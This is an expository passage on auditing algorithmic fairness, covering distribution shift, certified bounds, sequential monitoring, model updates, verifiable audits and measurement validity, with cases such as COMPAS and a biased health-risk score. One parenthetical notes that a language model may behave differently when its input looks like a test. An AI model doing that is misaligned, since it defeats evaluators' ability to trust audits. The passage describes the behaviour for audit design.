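Researchers classify distribution shifts by what stays the same. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, give definitions of the two best-known kinds. Under covariate shift, people in a given group with given features have the same chance of each outcome as before. Under label shift, people in a given group with a given outcome have the same features as before. The rural branches caused a covariate shift, and the recession caused a label shift. For a fixed model that decides from an applicant's features, the consequences are:

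| What changes | What stays the same | Parity gap | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of applicants (covariate shift) | Chance of repayment, given the features | Can change | Can change |
| Repayment rates within groups (label shift) | Features of good payers and of defaulters | Can change | Unchanged |
| Sizes of the groups | Everything within each group | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Chance of repayment, given the features | Features of applicants | Unchanged | Can change |

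The lender can use this table only if it knows which kind of shift it faces, and several may happen at once. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) propose statistical independence tests to identify which shifts are present. They applied the tests in two medical settings and found cases where the real shift was more complex than the literature often assumes.

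### Guarantees for a limited shift

A lender who can't predict what kind of change will come may still be willing to assume a limit on its size. Chen and colleagues assume a limit on how far each group's distribution can move, and look for the largest disparity that any population within those limits could produce. One of their bounds is the original disparity plus, for each group, the largest allowed shift multiplied by the fastest rate at which the disparity can grow with that shift.

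In the rural example, a group's approval rate changes by 0.4 times the change in its urban share. If neither group's urban share can move by more than 0.10, a gap of zero can grow to at most 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.08, which is within the tolerance of 0.10. But B's urban share moved by 0.25, so the guarantee would not have applied.

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) measures shifts by the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one population into another. In the simplest version, each applicant's features can move by at most δ, so only applicants within δ of the boundary between approval and refusal matter. The gap grows most if all the refused applicants in A who are within δ of the boundary become approved, and all the approved applicants in B who are within δ of it become refused. If these applicants make up 3% of A and 4% of B, the earlier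 lender's gap of 0.08 can grow to at most 0.15.

Other versions limit the average movement across the whole population, which makes small groups hard to protect. If the limit is 0.01 and a group makes up 20% of the population, a tenth of its members could move by 0.5. If the group makes up only 2%, all of its members could move that far.

Ehyaei and colleagues assume that nobody's group or outcome changes, so the shares of good payers and defaulters in each group stay fixed. No value of δ therefore covers the recession, which is the kind of shift that Asiaee and Aryan consider. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) offers another certificate, which covers every test distribution within a set distance of the training distribution. This certificate requires a bounded loss function and a limit on the shift within each subpopulation.

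None of these methods determines how large the limit should be. The limit is a prediction about future applicants, so a single test set can't confirm it. The lender could measure how much its applicants have changed from year to year and use the largest change, but that limit could be too small in an exceptional year.

### Fairness in other hospitals and later years

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on whether fairness transfers. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the training method and the demographic attribute. They tested the models on held-out images from the same hospital and on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness as the difference between groups in the rate of the more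 harmful error, such as missing a disease.

Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between a model's fairness gap across age groups in Boston and the same gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with groups defined by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

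In another test, Yang and colleagues trained a model on images from Stanford to recognise X-rays with no disease. A false positive here means that the model labels a sick patient as healthy. On the Stanford images, the false positive rates for women and men differed by 0.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. On the Boston images, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women than for men, because it had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

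A hospital choosing between models might pick the one with the smallest fairness gap on its own data. Yang and colleagues compared this rule with several others in 42 combinations of new dataset, diagnosis and attribute. On average, they got smaller gaps at the new sites by choosing the model whose internal representation of an image revealed least about the patient's demographic group. This finding is useful to developers who have no data from the new site, but it doesn't guarantee a small gap at any particular hospital.

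Fairness can also change over time within one health system. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (*Emerging algorithmic bias*, 2025) used records of 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and evaluated them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. All three were 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate for women at the start, and this difference grew over the decade.

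For pneumonia, another measure of fairness moved in the opposite direction. The model's predicted risks became less reliable for men but not for women, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. A hospital that tracked only this measure would have recorded an improvement in fairness, although the predictions had not become more reliable for either group.

### Looking at the data more than once

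To catch such changes, a lender can keep testing as decisions accumulate, but an ordinary 5% test holds the false alarm rate to 5% only if the lender tests once. Suppose the lender tests for parity after 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 applicants, and raises an alarm if any test is significant. If the true gap is zero, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. It would be 23% if the five tests were independent, but they overlap because each later sample includes the earlier applicants. If the lender keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm eventually becomes certain.

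If the lender plans exactly five equally spaced looks, it can test at about 1.6% each time to keep the overall rate at 5%. A confidence sequence lets the lender look and stop whenever it likes, without a plan. The sequence is a series of intervals, one after each decision, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give margins for both kinds of interval. For a fixed approval rate, t decisions and an error level δ, they are

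- at one time chosen in advance: √[ ln(2/δ) / 2t ]
- at all times together: √[ 1.1 × (2 ln(π ln t/√6) + ln(2/δ)) / t ]

where π is the usual 3.14. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 decisions, the margins are 0.043 and 0.094. For the gap between 800 applicants in A and 200 in B, allowing each group a 2.5% error, the margins at all times add up to 0.32. The corresponding figure for a single look was 0.157, so continuous monitoring with this formula detects only very large gaps until much more data arrives.

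Tests based on betting are often quicker. Say the lender wants an alarm if the approval rate in A exceeds the rate in B by more than 0.10. It starts with an imaginary dollar and takes applicants in pairs, one from each group:

1. If the model approves A's applicant and refuses B's, multiply the money by 1.36.
2. If it does the reverse, multiply the money by 0.56.
3. If it makes the same decision for both, multiply the money by 0.96.
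4. Raise an alarm if the money ever reaches $20.

Each of these factors is 1 + 0.4 × (difference − 0.10), where the difference is 1, −1 or 0. On average, the money stays the same if the true gap is 0.10 and shrinks if the gap is smaller. A gambler in this game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5% however long the lender keeps watching. If the true approval rates are 0.60 and 0.30, the alarm goes off after about 80 pairs on average.

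The population can change during this test without causing extra false alarms, as long as the gap stays within 0.10. But a long fair period makes the test slow to detect a later gap. After 1,000 pairs with equal approval rates of 0.60, the dollar has shrunk to almost nothing, and detecting the same gap of 0.30 would take over 2,000 more pairs. The lender can avoid this by dividing the dollar into 12 parts and using one part to start a new bet each month. A new bet then has to grow 240-fold to trigger the alarm on its own, which takes about 140 pairs.

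### Runtime monitors

Thomas Henzinger and colleagues have designed monitors, programs that estimate fairness while a system runs. Cano and colleagues survey these monitors using a simple model in which each decision is a coin toss, and the chance of heads (an approval) can change between tosses. A monitor reads each outcome and then returns an interval estimate. Measuring parity takes two coins, one for each group, and the parity gap is the difference between their chances of heads.

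The share of approvals so far is easy to monitor, because it only takes counting. The underlying chances are harder, and the long-run share is impossible to monitor without assumptions. Consider a system that refuses everyone for the first million applicants and approves everyone after that, and another that refuses everyone forever. Their long-run approval rates are 100% and 0%, but no monitor can tell them apart during the first million decisions. Each monitor therefore needs an assumption about how the chance of approval changes:

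| Assumption about the chance of approval | What the monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| It never changes | The present and future chance |
| It moves at random among a few values, and the monitor sees which one applies | Expected values a limited number of steps ahead |
| It moves at random among a few values that the monitor can't see | The long-run average |
| It changes by a known amount after each outcome | The current chance and the average so far |

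The monitor in the third row also needs an upper limit, τ, on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the process no longer depends on where it started. Cano and colleagues illustrate why with a process that rarely switches between approval chances of 0.9 and 0.1. Its long-run average is 0.5, but a monitor designed for a fixed chance would report a value close to 0.9 or 0.1 with high confidence. The correct margin of error at a single time is 3√τ times as wide as the margin for a fixed chance. If τ is 100, the monitor needs 900 times as many decisions for the same precision.

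The monitor in the last row subtracts the known changes from the outcomes to estimate the starting chance, then adds them back to get the current chance. This could suit a lender who knows exactly how each loan affects later decisions, but few lenders are likely to know that.

Equalised odds is harder to monitor than parity because repayments arrive months or years after the decision. In practice, nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, although Cano and colleagues note that the classical setting assumes the lender learns this about every applicant.

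Enforcers change a model's decisions to keep a fairness measure within a target range. One kind reverses a decision whenever the chance of meeting the target by a set date would otherwise be too low. This can guarantee that the measure meets the target, but whether an applicant gets a loan may then depend on who applied earlier, which would violate individual fairness.

### When the owner updates the model

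Owners often respond to drift by updating the model. Davis and colleagues also tested a system that recalibrated their hospital models whenever predictions became unreliable for patients as a whole. Over the ten years, it updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The updates brought the accuracy gap between women and men close to its original size for readmission and slowed its growth for mortality, but had no clear effect for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's calibration gap had narrowed without updates, and the updates reversed this because they improved predictions more for men. There were about ten times as many operations on men as on women, so an update that works well overall can easily fail to improve predictions for women.

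An update also invalidates a robustness proof, which applies only to the exact weights that the verifier analysed, unless the change in output is smaller than the proven margin. The two-unit network's output is at least 0.5 everywhere within a radius of 0.5 around (1, 0), so any update that changes the output by less than 0.5 throughout this region leaves the label unchanged. If the change could be larger, the developer has to run the verifier again.

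An auditor may want to know in advance which updates would preserve a fairness property. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers an owner who gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and names a class of models that might replace it, such as random forests. The auditor doesn't need to know what kind of model is in use now. A weak audit finds one model in the new class whose parity gap is as close as possible to the current model's. A strong audit finds the set of all models in the class whose gaps match the current model's within a tolerance. Ajarra and Basu call this set the prospect class.

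An earlier method by Yan and Zhang required the updated model to give the same answers as the original on a chosen set of people. Ajarra and Basu object that this set has to be so informative that the model could hardly change. Models in the prospect class can change more, since they only have to keep the same gap, but an allowed update can therefore reverse many individual decisions. For example, the current model approves 104 of the 200 applicants in B. A new model could approve the 96 applicants that the current model refused and only eight of those it approved, without changing the parity gap.

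For a finite class of N candidate models, a tolerance ε and an error level δ, the sample size for a weak audit is of the order of

(18/ε²) × ln(8N/δ)

Taken at face value with ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 86,000 decisions for 1,000 candidates and about 136,000 for a million. For one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a margin of 0.05 with about 3,000 people, half from each group. If the owner can wait until the new model exists, testing it on a fresh sample takes much less data than auditing every possible replacement in advance.

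For infinite classes of models, the sample size depends on how flexibly the models can treat the two groups. The usual measure of flexibility, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of people whom models in the class can classify in every possible way. Straight-line classifiers in two dimensions can do this for three people, giving eight patterns of decisions. Ajarra and Basu count only patterns that treat the groups differently, which leaves five if two of the people are from one group and one is from the other. Their SP (statistical parity) dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the largest such count, and it is never higher than the VC dimension.

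They prove that a weak audit is possible only if the SP dimension is finite, and that the sample size must grow at least in proportion to SP/ε². If a large neural network had an SP dimension of a million, the auditor would need about 400 million decisions for a tolerance ε of 0.05. No audit of either kind can work for a class with infinite VC dimension. In theory, this last result doesn't apply to real networks, because they have a finite number of weights, but the required sample could still be too large to collect.

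Ajarra and Basu tested their method on COMPAS and a dataset of student grades, replacing a simple logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. They used a finite sample of candidate models because searching the whole class is intractable. The paper's text gives an error below 0.005 in the estimated parity gap, but its summary of results with 1,000 samples lists errors of 0.023 for COMPAS and 0.008 for the student data. Even with the larger errors, the estimate would be useful to a lender with a tolerance of 0.10, but not to one that needs it to be accurate to half a percentage point.

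### When the auditor sees a different model

All of these audits assume that the owner shows the auditor the real model. A dishonest lender could keep a fair model for the auditor and use another for its customers. (A language model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, which a later section discusses.)

Cryptography can help with part of this problem. Toreini, Mehrnezhad and Van Moorsel (2023), in *Verifiable Fairness*, designed a protocol that lets anyone check a fairness calculation without seeing the data or the model:

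1. For each person in the test set, the owner records the group, the true outcome and the model's prediction. With two possible values for each, there are eight combinations.
2. The owner encrypts each person's combination and publishes it on a public board. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the encrypted entry is one of the eight combinations without revealing which.
3. Anyone can multiply the encrypted entries together. The random keys are constructed so that they cancel in the product, which then encodes how many people have each combination.
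4. These eight counts are enough to calculate the parity gap and the differences in true and false positive rates.

The protocol shows that the calculation is correct for the entries the owner submitted, but not that the entries are true. Every zero-knowledge proof would still be valid if the lender with a gap of 0.08 recorded 16 refusals in B as approvals, which would raise B's rate from 104/200 to 120/200 and bring the gap to zero.

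Toreini and colleagues state that they assume the owner submits its data and predictions honestly. They consider this reasonable because cheating would defeat the purpose of taking part in an audit. The assumption may hold for a company that volunteers, but it is a poor one for a company that faces a fine. They suggest the verifier could supply its own test data, so the owner controls fewer of the entries. This would keep the owner from falsifying the true outcomes, but the owner could still run a different model on the test data.

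To rule out a substitution, the owner would first have to publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor would test that model, and the lender would attach a proof to each later decision showing that the same model produced it. Applicants or a regulator would have to check these proofs. Such proofs usually rely on whole-number arithmetic, so they may cover a rounded version of the model. If so, the lender would have to use the rounded version for its real decisions.

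Even then, the lender could feed the committed model false information about an applicant, or test it on people who don't resemble its customers. A proof of parity on last year's applicants also remains valid after the rural branches open and the gap grows to 0.10.

An easier check is for the auditor to collect real decisions from applicants, together with the information they submitted, and run the audited model on the same applications. If 300 randomly chosen decisions all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model in use disagrees with the audited one on less than about 1% of applications. The sample has to come from the applicants because a lender that chose the 300 cases could leave out the ones that don't match.

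## Whether a fairness formula measures the fairness that was meant

Suppose a sound audit has shown that the lender's model satisfies equalised odds, and nothing has changed since.

To test for equalised odds, the lender had to fill in a column headed "would repay". Nobody can observe what a person would do, so the lender may have entered "yes" for anyone who missed no payments in the first year. It also had to record who belonged to group B, and it chose equalised odds over other formulas. A mistake in any of these steps could make the result irrelevant to whether the lender is fair.

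### Constructs and measurements

Social scientists have long faced this problem with constructs, which are quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies social scientists' methods to computer systems. To operationalise a construct, researchers choose observable data and a measurement model, which links the data to the construct. For example, they might use income to measure socioeconomic status, but this would underestimate the status of a wealthy artist who earns little.

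Even measuring an observable quantity requires assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Anyone who treated these errors as random would overestimate the height difference between the sexes.

A measurement should first be reliable. Test-retest reliability means that repeated measurements agree as long as the construct hasn't changed. The UK's Universal Credit system measured income unreliably because it added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefits. The developers could have found the error by moving the window a few days. An auditor can test a fairness metric the same way by recomputing it from a second sample or a different month's records. If the results differ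 by more than sampling error would explain and the lender's conduct hasn't changed, the metric is unreliable.

A reliable measurement can still measure the wrong thing, in which case it lacks construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The examples in this table apply them to the lender's parity gap:

| Aspect | Question about a fairness metric | Example |
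|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A lender that refuses everyone has a gap of zero, but few people would call it a model of fair lending. |
| Content validity | Does the formula cover everything in the chosen understanding of fairness, and nothing else? | The gap leaves out whether refused applicants can appeal. |
| Convergent validity | Does the metric agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | The gap is small, but investigators who submit matched applications find discrimination. |
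| Discriminant validity | Does the metric also capture something else? | The gap grew when the lender opened rural branches, although its model hadn't changed. |
| Predictive validity | Does the metric predict related facts that are not in the formula? | Lenders with smaller gaps should lose fewer discrimination cases. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does the metric support well-founded hypotheses about fairness? | Gaps should shrink after a ban on a discriminatory practice. |
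| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on the metric? | A lender could close the gap by lending to people in group B who will probably default, which would harm them. |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and say people have to argue for it, so no metric passes or fails this list as a whole. They also warn that agreement between two measures is weak evidence if both share a flaw.

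Fabris, Purpura and colleagues (2020) assessed their own metric in this way in *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement*. The metric measures how strongly a search engine responds to stereotypically gendered queries with documents whose language is gendered in the same direction. For example, a search for "nurse" might return pages full of words that people associate with women. The metric scores each word using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from how people use words in large text collections. Fabris and colleagues compared these scores with four stereotypes that psychologists had documented, such as the association of men with careers and women with family, and the scores matched all four. But they had no user study, so they couldn't assess predictive validity, and their results don't show whether a search engine with a high score strengthens anyone's stereotypes.

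### From a passed metric to a fair system

The inference from "the metric passes" to "the system is fair" needs four premises of its own:

1. The recorded outcome stands for the real one.
2. The records put people in the right groups.
3. The formula matches one understanding of fairness.
4. That understanding suits the use.

### Cost instead of need

A US health programme shows how much can depend on the recorded outcome. Health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to find these patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software automatically selected patients whose risk score was above the 97th percentile. The score was supposed to represent a patient's need for care,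 but the developers had trained the software to predict the cost of that care.

An auditor could have run several fairness checks on this software, with very different results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does changing only a patient's race change the score? | No, because race is not an input |
| Are selection rates equal? | No, the rate for Black patients is about 1.6 times the rate for white patients |
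| Do patients with the same score cost the same? | Roughly: $5,147 for Black and $4,995 for white patients at the median score |
| Are patients with the same score equally ill? | No: 4.8 chronic conditions for Black and 3.8 for white patients at the 97th percentile |

The first three checks give no sign that the software disadvantages Black patients, and the selection rates even suggest the opposite. Only the fourth check compares patients by their need for care, and it shows that Black patients had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern.

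The software made this error because it accurately predicted medical costs, which averaged $1,801 less per year for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because Black patients face more barriers to care and have reasons to trust doctors less. To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

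They also trained three new models in the same way, but with different outcomes to predict. For each model, the table shows what share of all costs and of all active chronic conditions the top 3% of patients accounted for, and what share of those patients were Black:

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
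| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients but had a much smaller effect on how well the models predicted costs. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new outcome that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

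Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The true difference in health could therefore be even larger than the recorded one. There was also some justification for using cost, since one aim of the programme was to save money. An auditor who accepted that as the only aim would have no reason to object to the score.

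### Arrests instead of crimes

COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess defendants, has a similar problem. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, and its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". But police leave many crimes unsolved and sometimes arrest innocent people.

The direction of the resulting bias is not obvious. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for. Some researchers therefore prefer to use only data on violent crimes, where police have less discretion. Fogliato and colleagues tested this idea on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest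 in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender.

These arrest rates could distort a fairness metric. Suppose a tool labels some defendants high risk, and police later arrest 28% of them in each racial group for a new violent crime. The tool appears to treat the groups equally. But if each reoffender commits one crime and arrests follow the rates above, the true reoffending rates are 0.28/0.56 = 50% for white defendants and 0.28/0.42 = 67% for Black defendants. For crimes where police arrest Black offenders more often, equal arrest rates would instead hide a higher reoffending rate among white defendants. COMPAS counts arrests for all kinds of crime, so nobody can tell from the arrest data alone which effect is larger.

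Much of the racial difference in arrest rates came from geography. In Memphis, 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, and police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In Nashville, 57% were Black, and the arrest rate was 54%. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Arrest rates also varied by crime, from about 73% for murders to only 29% for rapes, so a tool trained on arrests could badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders.

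Fogliato and colleagues don't think their data can fix the problem, because the data cover only crimes that police knew about. Police departments may also differ in what they record. An auditor can use such data to see how sensitive a fairness result is to arrest rates, but not to recover the true reoffending rates.

### When auditors have to guess the groups

US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race, except for mortgages. Auditors therefore often infer it from names and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines two sources of census data:

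P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.4 × 3)/(0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.67. The formula assumes that within each race, surnames are unrelated to where people live, but relatives with the same surname often live near each other.

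If the auditor assigns everyone to their most likely group, some people will be put in the wrong one. Say a quarter of the people labelled B really belong to A, and a tenth of those labelled A belong to B. If these errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.65. The lender's gap of 0.08 would be measured as 0.052. A gap of 0.12, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.10, would be measured as 0.078 and pass.

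In practice, the errors are often related to the decisions. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version of BISG that also uses first names on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, who had reported their own race. It labelled 65% of Black voters correctly and 32% as white. Xin and colleagues matched each voter with the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same zip code, and compared the average premiums of Black and white voters:

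| How the gap was calculated | Monthly gap |
|---|---|
| With reported race | $2.66 |
| With inferred race, if errors were unrelated to prices | $1.71 |
| With inferred race and actual prices | $3.42 |

Mislabelling alone would have reduced the measured gap by a third, but the audit with inferred race overstated the gap by 29%. The method infers race from addresses, which insurers also use to set prices. A white voter in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labelled Black, and if premiums are high there, this error raises the average premium for the group labelled Black. Adjusting for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment reduced both gaps, but the gap measured with inferred race was still larger ($2.27 against $1.74).

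Other studies that Xin and colleagues review found errors in both directions, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction. Xin and colleagues also cite a proof by Kallus and others that proxies generally determine only a range for the true disparity. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting one number, but the range may be too wide to show whether a lender passes.

The system in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) keeps each person's probabilities for six racial and ethnic categories instead of assigning each person to the most likely category. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but errors in the probabilities can still cause errors in the estimated disparity.

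Jacobs and Wallach object to inferring race or gender at all. Both are contested constructs whose meanings vary between cultures and over time, and they expect inference to cause harm even when auditors mean well. They prefer people to report their own group. Self-reporting is clearly better where possible, but an auditor who can neither ask applicants their race nor infer it cannot measure racial disparities. A reasonable compromise, where the law allows it, is to ask a random sample of applicants to volunteer the information and use their answers to check the inferred labels.

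### Criteria that exclude one another

Even with perfect records, an auditor has to choose a fairness formula, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, looked at the same scores and replied that equal shares of the Black and white defendants labelled high risk went on to reoffend.

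Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the difference in error rates follows directly from using a tool with Northpointe's property on groups that reoffend at different rates. The later version of the paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), gives the formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people the tool labels high risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders the tool labels low risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders it labels high risk.

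Counting people shows where the formula comes from. Take 1,000 people from each of two groups, with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone labelled high risk, so that 70% reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk but don't reoffend | 150 | 90 |
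| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 13% |

Someone who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label in group 1 as in group 2. Nobody designed the tool to do this, and retraining cannot prevent it while the other numbers stay the same. To lower the false positive rate in group 1 to 13% with the same PPV, the tool would have to miss 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%.

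The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no false positive errors. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were the same for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

These base rates also count re-arrests rather than reoffending. If police arrest one group more readily, some of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and some of the "false positives" may be people who reoffended without getting caught. Choosing the right one of the two formulas would not correct either error.

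### Disputes about values

Jacobs and Wallach argue that the COMPAS dispute was about values. Northpointe's criterion ensures that a high-risk label means the same for a Black defendant as for a white one. Equal error rates ensure that people who would not reoffend face the same risk of a wrong label in both groups. Each formula measures a different understanding of fairness reasonably well. Further mathematics can show what a court gives up by choosing one, but it can't settle which one the court should choose.

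They describe the choice between group and individual fairness in the same way, since it depends on how much each person's experience should count. They add that some understandings of fairness don't fit any formula of this kind. They think parity formulas could express at most one or two of the four philosophical accounts of equal opportunity they cite. Formulas that compare groups within a single system also don't account for past injustice. They argue that presenting the choice as technical makes it harder for the people most affected to take part.

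This is convincing for COMPAS, but it doesn't apply to every dispute about a formula. Obermeyer and colleagues and the manufacturer could agree that the sickest patients should get help and still disagree about whether cost measures sickness. That question is factual, and Obermeyer and colleagues answered it with data. Jacobs and Wallach themselves separate disagreements about how to measure one understanding of fairness from disagreements about which understanding to adopt. Many real disputes involve both kinds.

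An understanding of fairness can also be reasonable in general but unsuitable for a particular use. If a judge jails people with high scores, a false positive may put an innocent person in jail for months, so error rates matter a great deal. If a court uses the same scores to offer job training, a false positive does little harm, and whether the training reaches those who need it may matter more. Chouldechova makes the related point that a tool free of predictive bias can still have a disparate impact depending on how and where people use it. An auditor therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the tool is fair.

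### Can engineers test validity?

An engineer could object that requiring a validity argument makes fairness impossible to test, because such an argument has seven aspects and no pass mark, whereas a parity gap can be compared with a tolerance. A developer with a deadline might give up on measuring fairness altogether.

In the interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), some teams used fairness measures such as statistical parity and equalised odds. Others inferred fairness from accuracy and similar measures of overall performance, and a few had no metrics. Overall accuracy can be high even when a model does badly on a small group, so teams without fairness measures would learn more by using even a crude parity metric.

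*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that group metrics dominate the literature, while researchers apply individual metrics inconsistently. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that the papers often favour technical precision over social and ethical considerations. A metric's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it suits a given use.

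Jacobs and Wallach partly answer the engineer. They ask developers to state which understanding of fairness they are measuring, even if not everyone shares it. The lender might write, "People who would repay should have the same chance of a loan in both groups." Under that definition, the main metric should compare true positive rates rather than use the parity gap. The auditor can then check whether a year without missed payments is a good sign that someone will repay the whole loan. Someone with authority still has to choose the definition, but the engineer can test the rest.

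Recent work tries to make such checks routine. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) turns the aspects of validity into questions for developers, such as whether a proxy captures anything besides the intended construct. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) starts from the fact that hundreds of fairness benchmarks already exist, and recommends repairing them by stating where each one applies and involving the communities it concerns. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) extends the theory to AI agents, where an evaluation may pass through several automated stages and measurement problems can compound. (Validity raises further problems for language models, which a later section covers.)

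Other checks need only data. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health programme by comparing its scores with outcomes that its developers had not used, and any auditor with access to such outcomes can do the same. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a formal statistical test of whether a model predicts what it should better than something it shouldn't, such as race. With one outcome of each kind, the test works as follows:

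1. Recalibrate the model's score separately for each outcome, so that it gives the best available probability of that outcome.
2. For each person, calculate how wrong the probability was for each outcome.
3. Test whether the errors are larger for the forbidden outcome than for the permitted one.
4. If they are significantly larger, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

The auditor assumes the model is unfair until the evidence shows otherwise, as in an equivalence test. The auditor has to decide which outcomes are permitted, but doesn't have to choose a parity formula or a tolerance.

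Coston tested a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their undergraduate grades and admission test scores, using a version of the test with several permitted outcomes. The model passed for gender but not for race. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.89 for race. By this measure, the model was much better at identifying white students than students with good grades.

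The AUC is better evidence here than the failed test, because 93% of the students were white. A score with no information about race could be recalibrated to give everyone a 0.93 probability of being white, with an average logarithmic loss of 0.25. For an outcome that splits students evenly, such as above-median grades, an uninformative score has an average loss of 0.69. Recalibration doesn't remove this difference, so a model could fail the test even if its score contained no information about race. A second model, trained to conceal race, had a correlation of only 0.10 with it, compared with 0.39 for the first, but failed just as clearly. An auditor could reduce this problem by comparing each loss with that of an uninformative score.

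Coston also tested whether COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts that a defendant is under 25 or Black. COMPAS failed both tests, though it narrowly missed the threshold for race (p = 0.0255, against a limit of 0.025). Fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25, so the difference in base rates probably contributed to the result for age. Coston stresses that passing would not have shown that COMPAS is fair. A tool could predict re-arrest far better than race and still be a poor guide to who commits crimes.

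## Whether a robustness formula describes the robustness that was meant

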